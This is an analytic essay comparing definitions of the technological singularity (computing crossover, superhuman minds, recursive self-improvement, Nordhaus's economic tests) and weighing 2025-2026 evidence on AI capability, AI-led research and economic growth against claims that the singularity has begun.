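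If the premise is true, it creates a different problem for a crossover definition, because a superhuman mind would not need most of the world's computers. The Colossus 2 data centre alone has about 7% of the world's AI computing capacity. Given the right software, it can do the work of three million brains at the middle estimate, which is less than 0.04% of the human total. If somebody found that software, a greater-than-human mind could run there in 2026, five years before the crossover.

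Better algorithms further reduce the share of the world's machines that a superhuman system would need. Suppose it would need 1% today, and that over a year researchers halve the computing it requires while the stock of machines grows to 2.6 times its size. By the end of the year it would need only about 0.2%. The better algorithms would not change the crossover date, because the definition depends on total computing power, regardless of what the machines can do with it.

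Software might even transform the world without any new chips, as in Forethought's software intelligence explosion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses the condition for such a "software-only singularity". In the usual economic model, the growth rate of software efficiency A is proportional to

I^λ × A^(−β)

where I is the amount of research effort, λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The best evidence allows for returns high enough to produce accelerating growth, but the paper calls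 it inconclusive. If λ does exceed β, the upheaval could come while machines still had a small fraction of humanity's computing power.

A defender of this definition has two possible replies. One is to accept that superhuman minds may come before the crossover and still use "singularity" to mean the crossover. This is consistent, but it gives up the argument that made the crossover seem important. The other is to argue that one superhuman system could not do all the world's work, so a transformed economy would need machines in numbers comparable to people. That is reasonable for tasks that require constant attention, such as driving or nursing. But the computing needed for those tasks depends on the efficiency of the software, and it need not equal the total for human brains.

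### Why that date?

Kelly's essay also contains the best-known argument against treating any date on an exponential curve as special. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks nearly vertical at the right-hand edge. On a chart redrawn ten years later, that stretch looks flat and the new edge looks vertical. Kelly concludes that a singularity of this kind "is always near". One of Kurzweil's charts shows major events in the history of life and technology coming closer together, but it stops about thirty years before the present. When the writer Kevin Drum extended its line to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening at that moment. Kelly remarks that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a similar chart in 1800 and reached the same conclusion about his own time.

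Kurzweil rejected the extended chart. Its time axis is logarithmic and counts backwards from the present, so each step to the right divides the remaining time by the same factor, and the line cannot meaningfully be extended through the present. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but argued that its consequences vary along the curve. When the Arpanet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, it interested only a few thousand scientists. About ten years later the internet also doubled three times, from 10 million computers to 80 million, and changed the world.

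The internet example supports the idea that size can matter even when growth is smooth, but it does not support any particular threshold. Nobody would date the internet's transformation of society to the day when connected computers first outnumbered telephone operators. A threshold based on human brains likewise needs a better justification than being familiar.

A crossover definition escapes Kelly's argument in one respect, because the ratio of machine to human computation reaches one on the same date on any kind of chart. In 1800 the ratio was practically zero, and no choice of axes would have made it look close to one. This answers the objection that the date is an illusion, but not the objection that it is arbitrary. At current growth, machines would go from half the human total to twice that total in about a year and a half, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the crossover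 date to the start or end of that period.

The crossover is special for one quantity, the growth rate of machine and human computation combined, which rises fastest when the two shares are equal. If human computation stays constant and machine computation grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, the combined total grows by 16% over the next year when machines supply 10% of it, by 80% when they supply half, and by 144% when they supply 90%. Over the whole transition, the growth rate rises from nearly zero to 160%. Finney's 1998 remark about total brainpower and total computer power relied on a similar idea.

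This gives a defender a reason for choosing a ratio of one that does not depend on the upheaval itself. But the machine share rises gradually, taking about four and a half years to go from 10% to 90%. The rise also matters only if a machine operation can replace a brain operation. If machine operations are worth a hundredth as much as human ones for the work people care about, change is fastest when machine computation is a hundred times the human total, almost five years after the crossover.

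A reader of Kelly's essay also objected that phase transitions, such as water freezing, involve an abrupt change in how the parts of a system are organised, even though the temperature falls smoothly. This could help the defender, because computing power could pass a point where such a change occurs even if its growth rate is not special at any point on the curve. Kelly agreed, and admitted he had confused the singularity as a phase transition with the intelligence explosion that might lead to it. He thought a phase transition could come at any time. But nobody has explained why society should reorganise itself when machines perform as many operations as brains, whereas physicists can explain why water freezes at 0°C.

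### Two meanings in one argument

Some arguments avoid all these objections by changing the meaning of "singularity" partway through. A simple version goes like this:

1. The singularity is the time when machine computation overtakes human computation.
2. Machine computation will overtake human computation by 2036.
3. So the singularity will happen by 2036.
4. Nobody can predict what happens after the singularity.
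5. So nobody can predict what will happen after 2036.

The argument equivocates by using "singularity" in two senses as if it had only one. The first three lines are valid under a crossover definition. The fourth is Vinge's claim about a world with greater-than-human minds, and any plausibility it has comes from those minds. If we replace the word with its meaning in each line, the argument moves from a count of operations to the unpredictability of superhuman minds without establishing that such minds will exist by 2036.

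Kelly makes the same shift in his own summary of Kurzweil. He compares the processing power of neurons and transistors, then treats the result as the point where computer intelligence exceeds human intelligence, which he calls the "cross-over singularity". He then describes this as a point beyond which people cannot imagine what happens. Kurzweil called the first step an oversimplification, saying that his brain estimate covered only the hardware requirement and that he had analysed the software separately.

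Even minds much faster than human ones might not produce Vinge's limit of prediction. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that future AI would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Any computer above a fairly low threshold can simulate any other, though perhaps very slowly, and he suspects that something similar holds for minds. People could then understand a being that thought ten thousand times faster, but only by replaying events in extreme slow motion. One day of its thought would take a person about 27 years to follow. In practice this may differ little from Vinge's limit, but it is a limit on keeping up, which a historian with enough time could overcome.

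Yudkowsky, commenting on Aaronson's post, again urged people to distinguish between his three schools of thought. He also said that Moore's law cannot be used to predict when AI will arrive, because nobody can forecast fundamental research breakthroughs. He meant this as a warning to sceptics as well as enthusiasts, since people who do not know how to build something tend to think it is far off even when it is five years away.

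A defender can repair the five-line argument by adding the premises that more computation brings greater intelligence and that greater intelligence brings upheaval. The conclusion then depends on those two premises, and calling the crossover "the singularity" is not evidence for either.

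## What counts as evidence under each definition

The same fact about AI can support the claim that the singularity has already begun under one definition, count against it under another, and be irrelevant under a third. Several well-known people in technology made this claim in 2025 and 2026, and we hold it fixed here to compare the definitions. A fact supports the claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, counts against it if it is less likely, and is irrelevant if it is equally likely either way.

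### What AI systems can do

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI models now reach top scores within months on tests that were supposed to stay hard for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, the test had become too easy to be useful.

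METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates each task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the result was at least 16 hours. METR could not be more exact without adding new tasks to its test. The model fails about half of the tasks of that length, so the result doesn't mean that it can replace a person for two working days.

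*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on AI research tasks, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but did badly on complex debugging. The paper measures overall ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The score has risen by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used in training.

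### How much AI research they do

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the figure is based on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of the work under close direction. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that the index is a prototype that Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages.

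Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the share of work that Claude leads does not show how much faster the research goes. If the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now took none, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people still have to supervise. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code.

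### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They use "intelligence explosion" much more strictly than Good did, only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

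r × e × c > 1

where r measures how much extra research effort improves algorithms, e how much more capable AI adds to research effort, and c how much better algorithms add to capability. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The paper sets r at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It sets c at 6.5, based on how the capabilities index rises with training computing. So e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

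The best available estimate is that each additional point makes engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

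This estimate is rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true return even further below the threshold. But they also think the return has been rising, and an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return over those points would be 19%, above the threshold. They conclude that AI is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration now but could enter one soon.

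An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until something AI cannot yet improve holds it back.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when growth of the whole economy passes 20% a year, a rate at which output doubles in under four years. He considers the point when cheap computers match the brain's computing capacity an important milestone, but argues that faster computers need not make the economy grow faster. Production also needs labour, energy and materials, and people need things, such as food, that electronic output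 can't replace.

In his model, growth depends on how easily producers can replace other inputs with computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution is above one, information technology makes up a growing share of the economy and growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. If substitution is difficult, the inputs that improve slowly limit growth, however good the computers are.

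Nordhaus, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2021, applied six tests of this mechanism to American data up to about 2015. Two were weakly positive, and the other four were negative or ambiguous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Are we approaching the singularity*, counts two passes out of seven, probably by including a test of consumer demand, which was also negative. Even the positive trends, if they continued, would take about a century or more to produce a singularity.

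The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of the six tests every month and adds others.

| Nordhaus's test | Result in 2017 | Update of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Left out as hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
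| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Left out because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Left out for lack of regular data |

Of the tracker's twelve indicators, two showed strong evidence of an economic transformation in July, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence". The lab compares each indicator with the range that ordinary fluctuations around its 2010 level would produce. A value in the top 20% of that range is mild evidence, and one in the top 5% is strong. Even if nothing had changed, two or three of the twelve would probably count as mild or strong evidence by chance.

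Six did, which is more than expected by chance, but some of the indicators overlap and, by design, the method counts long-running trends as evidence. Capital's share of income, one of the two strong indicators, was already rising before modern AI. Growth in output and productivity, the most direct indicators of a transformation, were neutral.

Economists also disagree about the recent productivity figures. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that a rise in 2025 marks the start of the payoff from AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds it more likely that firms were shedding surplus workers they had kept on in 2020 and 2021. Either would raise output per worker, but only a payoff from AI would be evidence about a singularity.

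Failing Nordhaus's tests doesn't rule out an economic singularity, since a sudden one might not show up in economic statistics until it had started. The tests also depend on his theory, which assumes that capital can easily replace labour. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), output becomes infinite in a finite time even without that assumption. In that model, machines improve as the economy produces more data, and the economy invests part of its growing output in more machines.

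### The same facts under five definitions

The table below applies these facts to the claim that the singularity has begun. It also uses the fact that, at the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, the world's AI chips had about 0.5% of the computing power of all human brains in March 2026. "Accelerating growth" here refers to Nordhaus's definition.

| Fact | Superhuman minds | Limit of prediction | Self-improvement | Accelerating growth | Computing crossover |
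|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models master hard tests within months and can do some 16-hour tasks | Weak support | Irrelevant | Weak support | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Test scores rise steadily with training computing | Irrelevant | Counter-evidence | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research (August 2026) | Weak support | Irrelevant | Support | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
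| Each capability point makes research about 9% more productive, not 15% (September 2026) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Counter-evidence | Weak counter-evidence | Irrelevant |
| Most of Nordhaus's tests fail, and output growth is still normal (July 2026) | Irrelevant | Weak counter-evidence | Irrelevant | Counter-evidence | Irrelevant |
| AI chips have about 0.5% of humanity's computing power (March 2026) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Counter-evidence |

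Claude's share of the research supports Yudkowsky's core claim that AI helps to improve AI. The 9% estimate counts against his stronger claim that this feedback runs like a chain reaction. If the self-improvement definition requires only feedback, one can say that the singularity has begun, but if it requires a chain reaction, the singularity probably has not begun.

The 9% estimate has little bearing on whether superhuman minds exist, because developers could build one by using more chips and more human researchers, even if AI contributed little to the work. The estimate is slight evidence against explosive economic growth, since it suggests that one possible cause of such growth is still too weak.

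The economic figures are weak evidence about self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI might improve very quickly at mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, while most of the economy changed slowly. That could be a singularity under a self-improvement definition, but it would not be under Nordhaus's.

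Rapid progress on tests gives little support to the limit of prediction, because the designers misjudged how soon models would master their tests, not what mastering them would look like. The steady relation between training computation and test scores is evidence against the limit, since it lets people forecast part of AI progress fairly well. This evidence is not strong, because a forecaster could predict a model's score without knowing how the model would change society.

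Only one fact in the table bears on the computing crossover. At current growth, it implies a crossover in 2031, so it would count as evidence for the opposite side if the claim were that the singularity is less than ten years away.

The case against self-improvement is also weaker for the next ten years than for the present, because the return to capability seems to be rising. But forecasters in a 2025 METR study, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, did not think a large acceleration was likely soon. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing (training computing combined with better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%.

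### Claims that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman made the best-known claim in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." "Event horizon" suggests the limit of prediction, and "takeoff" suggests self-improvement. The event horizon claim fits badly with the rest of the essay, in which Altman predicts systems that can work out new insights in 2026 and robots that can do real-world tasks in 2027. If he can make such predictions, he has not yet reached a strict limit of prediction.

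Self-improvement is the more charitable reading. Altman described AI that helps researchers as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without human help. Anthropic's later figure supports the modest claim that AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate counts against stronger claims, such as that AI progress would keep accelerating without growing investment.

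Elon Musk also said that the singularity had begun, but he gave no definition in the statement that Kahn reports. No fact can count for or against his claim until he defines the term. Demis Hassabis's remark that humanity is "in the foothills" has the same problem, though it is a weaker claim because it implies that the singularity has not fully arrived.

The Collisons gave a starting date but no definition. Their evidence concerned new businesses, which suggests they meant some form of accelerating economic change. If they meant explosive growth in the whole economy, Stanford's tracker is evidence against their date, because output growth was still near its historical average in July.

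Jack Clark's claim in October 2026 was clearer because he used the pace of science as his measure. In May, according to Cunningham and colleagues, he had given a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The two statements are consistent, because he can think that science has already accelerated and still be unsure when AI will fully automate its own development. But under a definition based on full automation, Clark's forecast implies that the singularity has not begun.

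Anthropic, the company he co-founded, has been more cautious. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic described three possible paths: progress might stall, AI might greatly increase what people can do while people stay in charge, or AI might take over its own improvement completely. The company placed itself on the second.

At the middle brain estimate, a crossover definition would make every claim that the singularity has begun about five years too early.

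### Three hypothetical cases

Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity*, offers a useful way to see what a surprising result would refute. He divides the idea into three steps: people build human-level AI (A), it rapidly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people (B), and this transforms the world (C). Since each step requires the one before, the probability of the whole sequence is

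p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B).

Nielsen thinks a moderate person could put the probability that the whole sequence happens within a century between about 1% and 50%. The sequence does not include a computing crossover as a step.

**The crossover passes and little changes.** Suppose the total computing power of machines overtakes that of all human brains in 2031, based on the middle estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2035, machines still cannot do most jobs, and the economy is growing at its usual rate. Under a crossover definition, the singularity still happened in 2031. But the argument that the crossover would transform the world was wrong, because either more computation did not bring greater intelligence or greater intelligence did not bring upheaval.

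Vinge's definition would also survive, since he had allowed for powerful hardware without the software to match. Moravec's view would be harder to defend, since he expected intelligent machines to arrive at the pace of computing power. He could reply that the middle estimate is too low and that machines still fall short of the brain. At the high estimate, the crossover would come around 2036, so he could make this reply for only about another year.

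**A superhuman system appears before the crossover.** Suppose a laboratory builds a system in mid-2028 that surpasses every person at every intellectual task, including AI research. At the current growth rate, machines would then have about 4% of humanity's computing power. The singularity as Vinge defined it would have arrived within his window of 2005 to 2030, but under a crossover definition it would still be about three years away.

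If superhuman AI appeared before machines overtook humanity in total computing power, that would refute the claim that machines must overtake humanity first. It would not refute Vinge's view that computers should first be as powerful as a single human brain. If the AI appeared by 2029, Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by that year would have come true, and his date of 2045 for the singularity would remain open.

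The new system would still have to improve itself and transform the world. In Nielsen's formula, p(A) would rise to 1, but his moderate ranges for the other two steps would leave the probability of a singularity between 6% and 64%. If the system failed to design a better successor, or each generation improved less than the last, Good's intelligence explosion would not follow. If superhuman minds arrived as Vinge predicted but people could still forecast the future as well as before, he would have been wrong about the limit of prediction.

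Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came after 2030. If 2030 passes without superhuman machines, he will have been wrong about the date, unless someone has reached superhuman intelligence another way, for example by linking people closely to computers. His definition would still stand in either case, just as Good's did when his prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 failed.

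Kurzweil's 2029 prediction would be wrong only if machines had also failed to match human intelligence, since they could match it without exceeding it. His 2045 date would become less likely but would not yet be wrong. A crossover definition would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on intelligence. Someone who used the low brain estimate might say that the singularity had happened in 2027.

A missed deadline is much stronger evidence against a forecast of 2030 than against one of 2110, and longer forecasts would hardly change. Nielsen, writing around 2010, allowed a century. Suppose someone gave human-level AI an 80% chance over that century, spread evenly across the years. After twenty years without it, that person should still give it about a 76% chance over the remaining eighty.

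### Changing a definition after the fact

A forecaster can defend a failed prediction of the singularity by switching to another definition. Someone who predicted superhuman minds by 2030 could say in 2031 that "singularity" had meant faster scientific progress, or a computing crossover. Suppose five definitions each have an independent 30% chance of being met by a certain date. A forecaster who chooses one beforehand has a 30% chance of being right, but one who chooses afterwards has an 83% chance, because meeting any of the five is enough.

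Sceptics can also make their position impossible to disprove if they predict that no machine will pass a certain test and then, after one passes, decide that only a harder test counts. They may be right that the first test was too easy, but they should still accept that their original prediction failed.

Forecasters can fairly use different definitions, as long as they don't switch definitions to avoid admitting a mistake. The American Interest pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil expected the singularity later than Vinge did because Kurzweil's definition required more than machine intelligence. Both men had made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, so readers could judge each forecast by its own definition.

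A revision is legitimate when its author has a reason for it other than the failed forecast, announces it openly, and still counts the old forecast as a failure. An earlier version of Stanford's tracker followed progress towards "explosive economic growth". The July 2026 version tracks a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The change did not rescue a failed forecast, since neither version found decisive evidence. But the new target has no exact growth rate, so it will be harder to tell whether the economy has reached it.

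The lab kept both of the tests that Nordhaus had found positive and dropped three of the four that he had not. This pattern looks suspicious, though the lab gives a separate reason for each omission. For example, Nordhaus expected capital to rise relative to output as a singularity approached, while the lab argues that the ratio would fall because each unit of capital would eventually produce more output. The lab also added new indicators, several of which turned out neutral. Anyone who still distrusts the selection can apply Nordhaus's original six tests to new data.

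Kurzweil kept the date of 2045 while changing the quantity behind it, which makes the date harder to test. But he has also acknowledged evidence that does not fit his expectations. In his 2024 book, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he admits that productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, although information technology should have raised it.

Stating the tests beforehand guards against convenient revisions. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) sets out one test for claiming a singularity and another for ruling one out. Both use p, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%, which corresponds to φ in Sandberg's growth equation. To claim a singularity, someone must find a period in which p is above 1 and no physical limit, such as power or memory, holds progress back. To rule one out,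 a sceptic must show that even the upper estimate of p is at most 1 in every period, and must also verify the physical limits. If the evidence meets neither standard, the result is inconclusive.

Likewise, a forecaster should revise the estimate of the brain's computing power only in response to evidence about the brain. Suppose a forecaster uses the middle estimate, which puts the crossover in 2031, and nothing much happens that year. Switching to the high estimate would move the crossover to 2036. That would be reasonable if neuroscientists had meanwhile discovered that neurons do far more computing than they had thought. If the only reason is that 2031 was disappointing, the forecaster is choosing a number to keep the singularity in the future, rather than estimating the brain's computing power.
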